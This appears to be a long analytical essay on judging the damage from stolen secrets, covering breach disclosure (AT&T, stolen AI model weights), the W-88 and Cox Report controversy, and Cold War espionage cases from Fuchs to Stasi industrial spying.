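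The American telephone company AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records. It later established that hackers had taken files between 14 and 25 April, so the copying continued after the warning. The files recorded the calls and texts of nearly all its mobile customers over about six months of 2022, but not their contents. The Justice Department approved a delay in public disclosure on 9 May and another on 5 June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 12 weeks after the warning.

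The department did not publish its detailed reasons. Call records can reveal whom an official or an informer talks to, and the people holding the files might have learned from an announcement how valuable they were. But customers with their own reasons to hide their contacts, such as journalists' sources, received no warning during those weeks. AT&T also stated in its filing that it did not expect a material effect on its finances. A rule written for investors is a poor substitute for one about dangerous thefts if a loss that worried the Justice Department could barely affect a company's accounts.

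### Whether to disclose early

An early warning is most useful to people who can act on it. Customers whose passwords may have leaked can change them, even if it turns out nobody took anything. The public can do very little about stolen model weights. A government might be able to seize the server that holds them, and other AI companies can look for the same intruder on their own networks, but both need to hear quickly.

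The threshold for protective measures, cost divided by avertable loss, also applies to disclosure. Suppose prompt action would avert a loss of $100 million if the theft is real. If a confidential report costs $1 million in staff time and legal fees, it is worth making when the probability of theft is above 1 per cent. If a public announcement would avert the same loss but cost $50 million in lost business, the threshold is 50 per cent. A company that suspects a theft of weights should therefore usually tell the government in confidence well before it has enough evidence for a public statement. California has a confidential portal for incident reports, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to use it for a theft that has hurt nobody.

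Early reports do add work when investigators are busiest. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites a federal count of 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form. He argues that governments should first decide what they want a report for, then set its deadline and contents accordingly. This makes sense for stolen weights. An agency that wants to warn other companies needs the intruder's methods within hours but can wait for the list of files. Investors need an estimate of the loss, which takes longer.

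Disclosure can also help intruders, because one who is still inside the network can learn from a public filing that the owner has noticed. Item 1.05 does not, however, require technical details that would impede the response. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, the ransomware gang AlphV tried to use it against one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, by complaining to the SEC that the company had failed to disclose the attack. The banking associations later cited this kind of extortion as a reason to repeal the rule.

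Fear of having to issue a correction is a weaker reason to wait. Okta's second announcement was embarrassing mainly because the first had given a small, exact number without making clear that it might grow. The AI company in the example could avoid this on day 19 by giving both bounds. It would say that 1.1 terabytes had left its network, that it had not yet confirmed the theft of any weights, that the intruder could have copied the whole file, and when it would give its next update. If investigators later found a third of the file on the intruder's server, or found that the traffic was only a backup, the company could announce this without withdrawing anything it had said.

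## Inferring theft from an adversary's later weapons: the Cox Report

An owner whose records can't show what an intruder took may later conclude that a rival stole a design if the rival's product closely resembles the owner's or appears sooner than expected. The turbine maker could reason this way about its competitor's cooling channels. In 1999 American officials, members of Congress and physicists argued over whether the same reasoning held for China's nuclear warheads. Most of them accepted that China had obtained some secrets, but they disagreed about how many and what difference the secrets had made.

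### What a resemblance can prove

A resemblance between two weapons is good evidence of theft only if it would be unlikely without theft. Investigators tend to check only whether theft would explain the resemblance. For a nuclear weapon there are at least five other explanations. The rival's scientists may have worked out the design themselves (indigenous development). They may have found the useful parts in open publications, including documents the owner had declassified. Physics may have led both countries to similar designs, because any warhead for a small missile has to meet the same limits on size and weight. A third country may have helped. Kan (2000), in *China*, a report for Congress, mentions speculation that Russia or France had given China data from nuclear tests. And if the suspicion rests partly on a document or an informer, a foreign intelligence service may have planted it.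 Several of these explanations can be true at once, along with theft.

Suppose investigators start with a 50 per cent belief that a rival stole a design. They think the resemblance they see would appear 60 per cent of the time after a theft and 40 per cent without one. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so their belief should rise only to 60 per cent. If the resemblance would appear 2 per cent of the time without a theft, the ratio is 30 and their belief should rise to about 97 per cent.

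The strength of the inference therefore depends almost entirely on how often the resemblance would appear without theft. Investigators know least about this figure, because it depends on what the rival could have done alone. Shared features that serve no purpose are the best evidence of copying. Mapmakers, for example, have sometimes drawn a street that does not exist, because a competitor who surveyed the town would never draw the same one. A shared mistake is likewise better evidence than a shared success, because good engineers often find the same solution independently.

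A weapon's early arrival is harder to interpret, because it is early only relative to a forecast by the owner of the secrets, and that forecast may have been wrong. An agency that underestimates a rival's scientists will mistake their ordinary progress for theft.

### The Chinese tests and the walk-in's document

American investigators had reasons to suspect China before they saw any resemblance between the two countries' weapons. Kan describes two earlier cases. In one, China allegedly obtained data on the neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in the late 1970s or early 1980s. The suspect lost his job, but prosecutors never had enough evidence to charge him. In the other, the scientist Peter Lee admitted telling Chinese colleagues in January 1985 about his classified laser research at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. These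 cases justified thinking from the start that theft was fairly likely, though neither concerned the warhead that later caused the most alarm.

That warhead was the W-88, the newest in the American arsenal, which the Navy carries on its Trident submarines. In 1992, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*, a series of Chinese nuclear tests suggested that China was developing smaller and lighter warheads. American officials suspected theft because they did not think Chinese science was advanced enough to produce such warheads unaided. China went on testing until 1996.

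In 1995 an unknown Chinese "walk-in", or volunteer source, gave the CIA a pile of documents. One, stamped secret and dating from 1988, contained design information resembling that of the W-88. If the information came from the United States, it must have leaked by 1988. Press reports put the leak between 1984 and 1988.

Kan reports that suspicions about the W-88 led analysts to re-examine China's tests. Some officials had suspected theft from the tests alone in 1992, but anyone who examined the tests after reading the document was likely to interpret them as tests of an American warhead design. An assessor who treated those later interpretations as separate confirmation would be counting the document's evidence twice.

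The document's author apparently had American secrets by 1988, but the document isn't evidence that anyone used them in a weapon. The tests might be evidence of that, although a foreign government can measure only some of a test's effects from a distance, and these don't identify where the design came from.

The walk-in's motives were unclear. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, a former director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, pointed out in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, as one of several doubts, that nobody had explained why a Chinese agent would volunteer such an incriminating paper. The congressional committee that investigated the case reported that the CIA later decided Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in, though analysts still believed the document contained real American design information.

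That belief is reasonable, because China could not have planted secrets it did not have. Even a planted document can therefore prove possession. But an intelligence service that chooses which papers to hand over also influences what the other side concludes. It might want the Americans to think that it had stolen more than it had, or to look for the leak in the wrong place. A planted document is therefore weak evidence of how much else China had and whether China used any of it.

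### The finding that never reached the FBI

The Energy Department, which owns the American weapons laboratories, asked the right people about the document. In the summer of 1995 the head of its intelligence office, Notra Trulock, assembled a group that included scientists who had designed and tested dozens of warheads, along with intelligence analysts. The best public account comes from a Justice Department team under the prosecutor Randy Bellows, which later reviewed the whole investigation. Censors removed many lines from its report, including the text of the group's main findings, but the outline is clear from the chapter called *The Predicate*. (In police work the predicate is the set of facts that justifies opening a case.)

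The group met four times. On 8 September 1995, after long arguments over individual words, it set down its conclusions in nine points on two pages. Only two points drew dissent. The members agreed that China had obtained classified information, and they thought the information had helped Chinese scientists learn what was achievable and avoid dead ends. But they described the compromise as limited and left open the possibility that China had made its advances by its own work.

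The Energy Department's intelligence office sent the nine points to the CIA but not to the FBI, which was responsible for catching the spy. Officials wrote the FBI a letter on 25 September and briefed its agents on 31 October, without providing the document or bringing any of the weapons designers. The document was two pages long, so there was little need to summarise it. Bellows's team concluded that the officials overstated the finding and presented their version as the experts' unanimous view. Exactly what they told the FBI is not clear from the censored text.

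On 16 and 17 May 1996 the group met again to brief the department's deputy secretary and reaffirmed its nine points. Eleven days later the department sent the FBI a report that still contained the overstated version. The FBI did not recognise the error until 1999.

The mistake mattered because the supposed size of the loss determined where investigators looked. The limited information that China had definitely obtained had circulated widely among contractors, Defense Department employees and Energy Department staff at many sites, but the overstated version pointed to a much smaller group, mainly at Los Alamos. Investigators never properly identified the documents that contained the leaked information or the people who had received them. *The Predicate* concludes that the FBI spent years investigating a crime that nobody had shown to have occurred.

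Meanwhile, the Energy Department had been looking for a suspect. Bellows's next chapter, *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, describes an inquiry that started with a broad list of possible suspects but, after heavy editing of its report, concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, and his wife Sylvia. Bellows's team wrote that the inquiry "should have been a sieve" but became "a funnel". Lee's name was already in the case records in June 1995, months before the inquiry started. The FBI opened a full investigation of the couple two days after receiving the report and did not question its reasoning until December 1998.

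The FBI had several chances to find out what the experts really thought. The department invited it to join their review, but it declined. Its liaison agent at Los Alamos heard about the experts' debate in August 1995 and told headquarters. One FBI supervisor worried that the planned comprehensive review would take too long and wrote that "we only need, at least initially, a warm gun barrel". Such evidence might be enough to open a case, but it could not show how much China had taken.

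Bellows's team found no evidence that racial bias had led the inquiry to Lee. It thought Lee deserved investigation, but not as the only suspect. In December 1999 the government charged him with mishandling nuclear weapons information, not with espionage. He spent nine months in jail without bail before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000. The FBI had widened its search beyond Los Alamos in April 1999. Kan reports that by October 2000 it was concentrating on the Pentagon and its contractors, because intelligence agencies had concluded that China had acquired more secrets about missiles than about warheads. The Energy Department's inquiry had left out this wider group of possible sources.

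### The Cox Committee's worst case

The W-88 became a public controversy through a select committee that the House of Representatives created in June 1998, under the Republican Christopher Cox, to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee's staff heard about the W-88 only in mid-October. The committee took testimony about the losses on 12 November and 16 December and issued a classified report on 3 January 1999. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* describes the committee's record on the warhead as much thinner than its record on the satellite companies.

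The declassified version, the Select Committee's *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), appeared on 25 May and soon became known as the Cox Report. It states flatly that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. The committee listed seven warheads, including every type then deployed on American long-range ballistic missiles. It judged that the stolen secrets had brought China's design information level with America's, and that China would use them in its next generation of weapons.

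Stealing information on a warhead can mean taking anything from one measurement to a set of blueprints. Time's *The Next Cold War* observed that the W-88 document, which came from a walk-in, was also a major part of the evidence for the theft of four other designs, and that neither intelligence agencies nor arms-control experts knew whether China had detailed specifications for them. Even if China had full blueprints, that would not have shown that it had built anything from them.

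The committee also treated some ordinary contact as suspicious. In a passage on the theft of warhead designs, it cited remarks by the Chinese premier, Zhu Rongji, about wide-ranging scientific exchanges with the United States. Panofsky, who was present when Zhu made the remarks in November 1998, wrote that the meeting dealt entirely with unclassified research in high-energy physics and that the physicists had asked Zhu for more money.

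The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats all approved the report, but two of the Democrats soon criticised it. The Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage* quotes John Spratt as saying the report contained statements that "will not bear scrutiny". Norman Dicks expected outside experts to challenge "some of our worst-case conclusions". Cox told NBC News that no other country had stolen so much from the United States. The Cox Report used a worst case both to decide which secrets to treat as lost and to describe what China had done.

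The committee's one good defence was that readers of the public version could not see all the evidence, because the Clinton administration had refused to release other significant findings, according to a note at the front. But the intelligence agencies, which had access to that evidence, had already published a more cautious conclusion.

### What the intelligence agencies concluded

The Cox Committee had recommended a full damage assessment. In February 1999 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, gave the job to Robert Walpole, the government's senior intelligence analyst for nuclear programmes. Walpole's team included people from the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense, State and Energy departments, as well as weapons designers from the national laboratories. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), published on 21 April, contains the unclassified findings.

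Walpole told the team to separate what they knew, what they didn't know, what they couldn't know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience. The published findings aren't labeled this way, but most fit one of these categories.

| Category | What belongs in it | A finding from April 1999 that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Know | Facts the evidence establishes | China obtained classified American weapons information by espionage |
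| Don't know | Facts that more investigation might establish | Whether China passed this information to other countries |
| Can't know | Questions the evidence within reach could not answer | How much each source of information contributed |
| Judge | Conclusions the evidence supports but does not prove | The stolen information "probably accelerated" work on future weapons |
| Speculate | Possibilities that rest mainly on experience | With newer designs in hand, China might worry less about sharing old ones |

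Separating "don't know" from "can't know" helps an agency decide where to spend money. It can reasonably pay to find out whether China shared the designs, because a spy or an intercepted message might reveal it. How much each source contributed is much harder to establish. Walpole's team listed espionage, contact with foreign scientists, conferences and publications, leaks to the press, declassified American documents and China's own work, and found that the share of each "cannot be determined". Even with a complete list of the stolen papers, the team would have needed to know how long Chinese scientists would have taken without them.

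That missing figure is why "probably accelerated" came without a number of years. Suppose analysts think that Chinese scientists working alone would have needed 12 to 18 years to develop a small warhead, and that the work actually took 12. Outside help then saved them between zero and six years. Espionage accounts for only part of the saving, because open publications and visits to American laboratories also helped.

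Some of those visits were made openly. Physics Today's *The Chinese Nuclear Tests, 1964–1996* describes Chinese visitors to the American weapons laboratories as scouts. One of them, the physicist Yang Fujia, came to Los Alamos alone in June 1988. Danny Stillman, who ran intelligence there, was glad to see him because he had found that asking a knowledgeable visitor direct questions often worked best. Stillman later made ten trips to China's nuclear facilities. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China’s dangerous nuclear game*, Stillman credits China's success to published papers and foreign-trained students as well as to espionage and talent. He thought China had matched American knowledge with about 4 per cent as many tests. China started later and knew from the beginning that such weapons could be built, which may partly explain the low number of tests, though that number still looks suspicious.

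Walpole's team found that espionage had so far produced no apparent modernisation of China's deployed strategic forces. The team also said that by the 1980s Chinese leaders feared an enemy could destroy their missiles on the ground, and wanted lighter warheads for mobile missiles. China was therefore likely to try to build small warheads whether or not anyone had leaked the W-88 design.

The team was blunter than the Cox Committee about blueprints. According to the Arms Control Association, the team wrote that "we do not know" whether China had acquired any. The Cox Report appeared five weeks later with its broader claims largely unchanged.

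### Two outside reviews

The White House arranged for a panel of outsiders to check Walpole's work. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chaired the panel, which included former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and former Livermore director John Foster. The members read the assessment, questioned the team and agreed with the result. Kan notes that some people thought such a review was needed because critics might otherwise accuse the agencies of protecting the administration's friendly policy towards China. Press reports had alleged that in 1997 a White House official asked the CIA for a second opinion that played down the Energy Department's suspicions.

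Jeremiah's panel agreed with Walpole's team, which made it less likely that the team had reasoned badly or slanted its conclusions. But the panel worked from the same evidence, so its agreement did not make the theft more certain.

After the Cox Report, President Clinton asked former senator Warren Rudman, who chaired the President’s Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), to review security at the laboratories. Rudman and three colleagues spent 90 days on the review and published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* in June. They called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" and wanted a more independent agency to run the weapons programme, which Congress created that autumn. They also complained that people had turned possible damage into probable disaster.

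Rudman's two conclusions are compatible, though politicians on each side tended to quote only one. Bad security means that more secrets could have been lost, but it is weak evidence that a spy took any particular one, because a laboratory can have bad security without anyone stealing from it.

### Panofsky's critique and Rostow's reply

The most detailed attack on the Cox Report came from outside the government. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, December 1999) contains four essays on the Cox Report's treatment of Chinese politics, nuclear weapons, laboratory exchanges and missiles. Michael May, another former director of Livermore, edited the collection, and Panofsky wrote the essay on weapons. The essays address what China had allegedly stolen beyond what was already public, whether that was enough to field new designs without testing, and how much such weapons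 would affect American security.

These are good questions for any assessor, because stealing a secret that its owner has already published does no further damage. The essays found that the committee had answered none of them properly. It presented no information tracing China's weapons to American sources, and readers could not tell how much China had learned by itself. Panofsky also caught simple errors elsewhere in the report. For example, the committee accused a Chinese scientist of taking the design of the Titan missile home from the United States, but the scientist had left too early to have done so.

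Panofsky's case is weaker on testing. The essays argue that theft was extremely unlikely to produce a new generation of warheads unless China could test them, and China had stopped testing in 1996. But if the W-88 information leaked between 1984 and 1988, Chinese scientists had at least eight years to test weapons based on it. Panofsky was right that there was no public evidence of any influence on Chinese weapons, but Walpole's team, which had seen the secret evidence, thought some influence was probable.

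Nicholas Rostow, a lawyer who had worked on the Cox Committee's staff, replied with a list of what he called 50 factual errors in the four essays. The essays do contain at least some careless mistakes. Johnston and colleagues date the Jeremiah panel's conclusions to 1998, although Tenet did not appoint Jeremiah until March 1999. Such mistakes are embarrassing when accusing others of sloppy research, but correcting them doesn't supply the evidence that Panofsky said was missing. The Cox Committee made the accusation, so even if all of Rostow's corrections were right, it still had to show that American secrets were in Chinese weapons.

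### Hui Zhang's history from Chinese sources

For a long time almost all the public evidence came from the American side. That changed with *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025), a technical history by Hui Zhang, a physicist who trained in Beijing and now works at Harvard. Zhang used memoirs and other publications by Chinese weapons scientists to reconstruct the purpose of each of China's 46 nuclear tests, according to a review by Zhao (2026), *The Bomb is Back*. The book describes a campaign to make warheads smaller, which began in the late 1970s. Zhang concludes that by 1996 the campaign had produced warheads roughly comparable to American ones in yield and efficiency for their size, according to Liang (2026) in *September 2026 Books of Note*.

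Zhang gives espionage little weight in this history. His account makes indigenous development more believable because it describes a series of steps rather than a sudden, suspicious success. It also shows that Western analysts had underestimated Chinese designers. This weakens the reasoning of American officials in 1992, who suspected theft because they thought Chinese science was not good enough.

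Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same book in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (2026). Zhang estimates that one Chinese warhead is 80 per cent as efficient as the American W-88 and that another is 90 per cent as efficient as the W-76, an older American submarine warhead. Both American weapons are on the Cox Committee's list. Schneider thinks the Chinese warheads could be versions of them, and adds that copies need not be exact, because China would have adapted the designs to its own needs.

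This is possible, since engineers do adapt what they copy, but the more differences Schneider allows, the weaker the resemblance is as evidence of theft. Suppose one theft in five would lead to a near-exact copy, and only one independent programme in a hundred would produce such a close match by chance. A near-exact copy would then have a likelihood ratio of 20. An independent programme might often produce a warhead that performs about as well as an American one but differs in other ways, so the ratio for such a warhead falls back towards the 1.5 of the earlier example. Schneider also cites a New York Times report of May 1999 that China based a new warhead on stolen American secrets. That report came out of the same investigations as the Cox Report, so it adds little independent support.

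Zhang's sources also have a serious weakness. Ray (2015) used similar memoirs in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, a study of the Chinese neutron bomb, and noticed that they began to appear in 2000, soon after the Cox Report. All of them stress self-reliance, and none mentions acquiring a foreign design. A Chinese weapons scientist would probably leave theft out of a memoir whether or not it had happened, and might never have been told where a useful number came from. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that no theft occurred.

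The dates and setbacks in the memoirs are more useful because they are harder to invent consistently across many authors. Ray traces the neutron bomb from a decision in 1977 to a successful test in September 1988, with five related tests between 1982 and 1984 and then a long pause. If China obtained a complete American design around 1980, taking eight more years to test the bomb successfully seems slow. It may have had only fragments of the design, or it may have been unable to make the parts. The pause also had political causes, including that the programme's main supporter lost influence. The chronology counts against the idea that China simply stole a blueprint and built the bomb, but it fits Walpole's judgement that stolen information helped Chinese scientists choose between approaches.

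The memoirs also suggest another reason for China's rapid progress in the 1990s. In 1986, Ray writes, the scientists warned their leaders that the United States and the Soviet Union might agree to ban nuclear tests, and proposed speeding up testing to finish their designs first. The leadership approved and funded the plan. An American analyst who saw the burst of tests but didn't know the scientists were trying to get ahead of a possible ban could easily have attributed it to stolen designs.

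The deadline, however, makes the value of any theft harder to judge. If secrets from the W-88 saved China two years before testing stopped in 1996, they may have determined whether China finished the warhead at all, not just how soon. Zhang's evidence can't settle this, because it doesn't show how close the scientists came to missing the deadline or what they would have done without American information.

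The finding that espionage had not changed China's deployed forces also applies only to the forces deployed when it was made. Zhang (2026) estimates in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China's arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to 620, and argues that the new force draws on designs China completed before it stopped testing. Anything stolen in the 1980s may therefore have had its main effect more than thirty years later. But Zhang argues that China expanded its arsenal because after 2011 it saw the United States as its main adversary, and because it feared that American weapons and missile defences could leave it unable to strike back. On that account, stolen secrets might have made some of the warheads possible but were not the reason China built so many.

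The best remaining evidence would be Chinese design records from before 1984. If they already showed the main features of the later warheads, the W-88 document would matter much less. If those features appeared suddenly between 1984 and 1988, and especially if an American mistake appeared with them, Schneider's reading would become much more likely. China has released no such records.

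## Checking Cold War assessments against Soviet and East German records

The collapse of the Soviet Union and East Germany opened some of their records, and defectors had already smuggled out others, so historians can now compare some old damage assessments with evidence from the other side. China has kept its weapons records closed. An assessment may be wrong about what the adversary took, whether the adversary believed it, or what it was worth. Belief matters because a government that suspects a trick may not use a genuine secret.

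### Klaus Fuchs and the atomic spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked on the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos and gave the Soviet Union detailed reports on them. American codebreakers had read Soviet messages from 1944 that contained his cover name. A memo from the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA, 1950) dates his identification to August 1949, the month of the first Soviet nuclear test.

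*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet programme by "18 months as a minimum". The others were Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in Canada; David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos; and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950.

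Fuchs had confessed, so the committee had good evidence of what he gave away. To estimate how much time this saved the Soviet Union, the staff considered how much the same information would have helped the United States. They reasoned that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further on by 1951. For example, the United States had built three kinds of plant for separating uranium and later relied almost entirely on one of them. Fuchs had worked on that one, so the Soviet Union could skip the other two. This method lets assessors use their own country's false starts as data, but it assumes that the other country would have made the same mistakes and faced the same shortages.

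Others guessed much higher, including William Laurence, the science writer of the New York Times, who thought the spies had saved the Soviet Union at least three years and possibly ten. Clement Attlee, the British Prime Minister, would not give a figure. Asked in June 1951 about publishing an account, he told the House of Commons that the government could only imagine what atomic knowledge the Soviet Union had, "because we cannot know" (Hansard, 1951).

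Russian archives and memoirs that became available in the early 1990s confirmed that the bomb of August 1949 was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage had saved one to two years. The committee's figure of 18 months is in the middle of that range, so it was a good estimate but too high for a minimum. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, which makes Laurence's figure of ten years very hard to believe. However, the designers had learned from building the copy and might have needed longer without it.

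Two things limited the value of the stolen papers. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet bomb project, feared disinformation, so Soviet physicists had to check the results themselves. The Soviet Union was also short of uranium, a problem the papers could not solve. Fuchs's reports on the hydrogen bomb were worth less than people feared in 1950, because they described a design that American scientists had abandoned by 1951.

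Laurence's figure may have seemed reasonable because the Soviet test surprised almost everyone. In July 1949 the CIA had judged that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. Anyone who attributed the whole gap between forecast and test to spies would have concluded that spying saved the Soviets almost four years. If Holloway is right, at least half of that gap was an error in the forecast.

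The committee was most clearly wrong about who had spied. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, had also given the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. AFSA's memo of August 1950 stated that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the ring, but Hall was never arrested, and the public did not learn of him until the mid-1990s.

The committee also assumed that the Soviet Union now had everything Pontecorvo knew, and argued that the consequences were therefore the same whether or not he had spied before he fled. That was sensible for deciding which secrets to treat as lost, but not for estimating how much time the Soviet Union had saved. Knowledge that arrived in September 1950 could not have helped with a bomb tested 13 months earlier. Historians still disagree about whether Pontecorvo spied in the West.

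The staff assessed Greenglass better. When his courier offered to visit him again, a Soviet officer said it was not worth the trouble. The committee used this to rank Greenglass last, although his sketches of the bomb had sounded devastating in court. Assessors rarely get such direct evidence of how a recipient valued the material it was given.

### The Cambridge spies

The Soviet Union's first knowledge of the atomic bomb projects probably came from Britain, according to an interview published by the Nuclear Museum. Its British sources included five men recruited in the 1930s after studying at Cambridge: Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. They later worked in the Foreign Office, the intelligence services and other parts of government.

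Burgess and Maclean fled to Moscow in May 1951. Assessors had no confession from either man and had to estimate the damage from what the two had access to. An American military assessment of 1955 assumed that everything Maclean had seen of Allied planning on atomic energy and on Europe had reached the Soviet Union. For these two men, the assumption was close to the truth. But the full loss was much larger, because investigators had not yet proved the case against the other three Cambridge spies. Philby fled only in 1963, and Blunt confessed the following year.

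KGB files that emerged in the 1990s show that the five delivered thousands of documents during the war. They also show that in October 1943 Moscow decided the whole group was probably a British deception, which no Western assessor had reason to expect. Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin describe the episode in *The Sword and the Shield* (1999), which draws on notes Mitrokhin made as a KGB archivist. Moscow's analysts could not believe that Britain would let former communists handle its secrets. They also found it suspicious that Philby and Blunt had named no important British agents in the Soviet Union, where Britain in fact had hardly any. Moscow sent a team to London to follow its own spies and did not fully trust them again until mid-1944.

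A truthful spy would also have reported no British network, but Moscow was so sure the network existed that it took the lack of names as proof of lying. The Soviet service did not generally undervalue stolen papers. In *The Theory and Practice of Soviet Intelligence*, Orlov writes from experience as a Soviet officer that his colleagues regarded only secretly obtained information as true intelligence.

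A Western assessor who assumed that the Soviet Union had used everything it received would therefore have overstated Soviet gains for those months. Counting on Soviet disbelief would still have been unwise, because assessors in London could not see the distrust, and Moscow kept the documents, which its analysts could reread once they had changed their minds.

### Jonathan Pollard

Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, spied for Israel from June 1984 until his arrest in November 1985. Before Pollard was sentenced in March 1987, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the court that he found it difficult to imagine greater harm to national security than Pollard had caused.

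The CIA finished a damage assessment that October. Pollard had pleaded guilty and agreed to talk, so the assessors could question him about what he had taken. They concluded that his operation had few parallels among known American cases. His first big delivery filled five suitcases. But a fuller version of the assessment, released in 2012, shows that his handlers wanted material on Arab countries, Pakistan and Soviet weapons, and had not asked for American military plans.

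In 1985 the KGB had also begun arresting the CIA's best sources in the Soviet Union, and it executed at least ten of them. Some journalists and former officials later suspected that Pollard's documents had reached Moscow by way of Israel and helped expose these sources. That accusation does not appear in the released parts of the CIA's assessment. In 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had given the KGB the names of most of these sources in June 1985. In 2001 it arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, who had betrayed some of the same people.

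Before 1994 the arrests in Moscow could seem to be evidence against Pollard, because few other explanations were known. After Ames confessed, they no longer counted against Pollard, since they would have happened without him. The documents Pollard gave Israel may still have reached Moscow. Israel has not published a full list of what it received, so in this case the correction came from catching other spies rather than from an archive.

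### The Farewell papers

In the 1970s most American officials underestimated the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. Weiss recalls in *Duping the Soviets* that he and a few government colleagues suspected an organised campaign. They had noticed, for instance, that a Soviet visitor to Boeing had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Intelligence officials replied that there was no evidence and they had no sources, though they had never asked anyone to look.

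In 1981 France told the United States about a source it called Farewell. He was Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who evaluated stolen technology, and he supplied 4,000 documents. The official view changed quickly, and by February 1982 the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* described a "massive well organized and centrally coordinated" effort.

The Soviet records were unusually good because the programme worked from specific requests and a state commission added up the results each year. Defence ministries requested particular items, such as the manuals for an IBM computer, and the commission set priorities and budgets and assigned the requests to the KGB and other collectors. The Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) published many of the totals. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors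 fully met more than 3,500 requests. They obtained over 400,000 technical documents and 30,000 pieces of equipment, and the ministries estimated that they had saved 1.4 billion rubles on research.

The paper states that the collectors met about a third of the requests each year. Weiss gives two-thirds to three-quarters. Both figures could be right, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If the collectors met a third of the outstanding requests every year, they would have met about 70 per cent of any year's list within three years.

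The value of the haul is harder to judge. Soviet engineers used about half of the equipment, but only about a fifth of the documents, to improve weapons and other military hardware. In one case they estimated that papers on the American F-18 fighter had saved five years in developing a radar. Yet the Department of Defense found that the basic time the Soviet Union needed to get an advanced weapon into service had stayed about the same. The Soviets seem to have used the savings mainly to build better weapons rather than to finish them earlier.

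The ruble figure is weak evidence. The department thought the total was conservative, but acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to make their own role look more important. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* warns that the people who wrote the Farewell papers had an interest in exaggerating their success to their superiors. The commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year for acquisitions, or 2.5 billion over five years, which is more than the savings it claimed. That comparison is rough, since the collectors may not have spent all the money and the savings figure left out capital costs and the military value of a better radar.

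From 1982 the tallies would also have been misleading because a commission counting the requests it had met would have recorded sabotaged goods as successes. Weiss proposed that the CIA use the list of unmet requests to supply the KGB with doctored goods, and he writes that flawed computer chips, turbines and factory plans reached the Soviet Union as a result. He claims the operation was a great success, but he is enthusiastic about his own idea, and the claim needs more support than he gives it.

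Despite all this theft, the Soviet Union was still 15 years behind in computers and microelectronics, according to a Soviet science adviser cited by Weiss. The gap might have been wider without the stolen designs.

### East German espionage and productivity

The economists Glitz and Meyersson (2017) tested that possibility in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, using East German records. East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in Western companies. Its foreign intelligence service logged each item it received in a database that survived the fall of the regime by luck. The paper uses the database's 189,725 entries on science and technology, which give the date, the source and a few keywords for each item.

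They assigned the most common keywords to 16 industries, so an item marked "microelectronics", for example, counted towards computers and electronics. They then compared the flow of stolen information into each industry with its total factor productivity, or how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If espionage helped, East German industries that had received more information over three years should have narrowed the productivity gap with their West German counterparts over the next three. They accounted for lasting differences between industries, changes that affected every industry in the same year, patent applications and how far behind each industry had started.

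Industries that received more information caught up faster. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information, a typical difference, narrowed the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points over three years. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a think tank's summary of the published study, gives a figure of 7.3 points.

The Stasi may have sent spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, or to those falling behind, which would distort the estimate. The economists therefore repeated the calculation using only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970, and then using the departure of productive informants, many of whom probably left because they retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger estimates. The economists also checked whether the stolen information appeared to help 18 other developed countries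 catch up with West Germany, which it should not have done, and found no such pattern.

The effect on the economy as a whole was modest. In the final version of their study, published in the *American Economic Review*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version put East German productivity at about 35 per cent of the West German level in 1989, so such a fall would have left it at about 30 per cent. The estimate is sensitive to method, and the 2017 figures imply a fall in the same ratio of only about 6 per cent.

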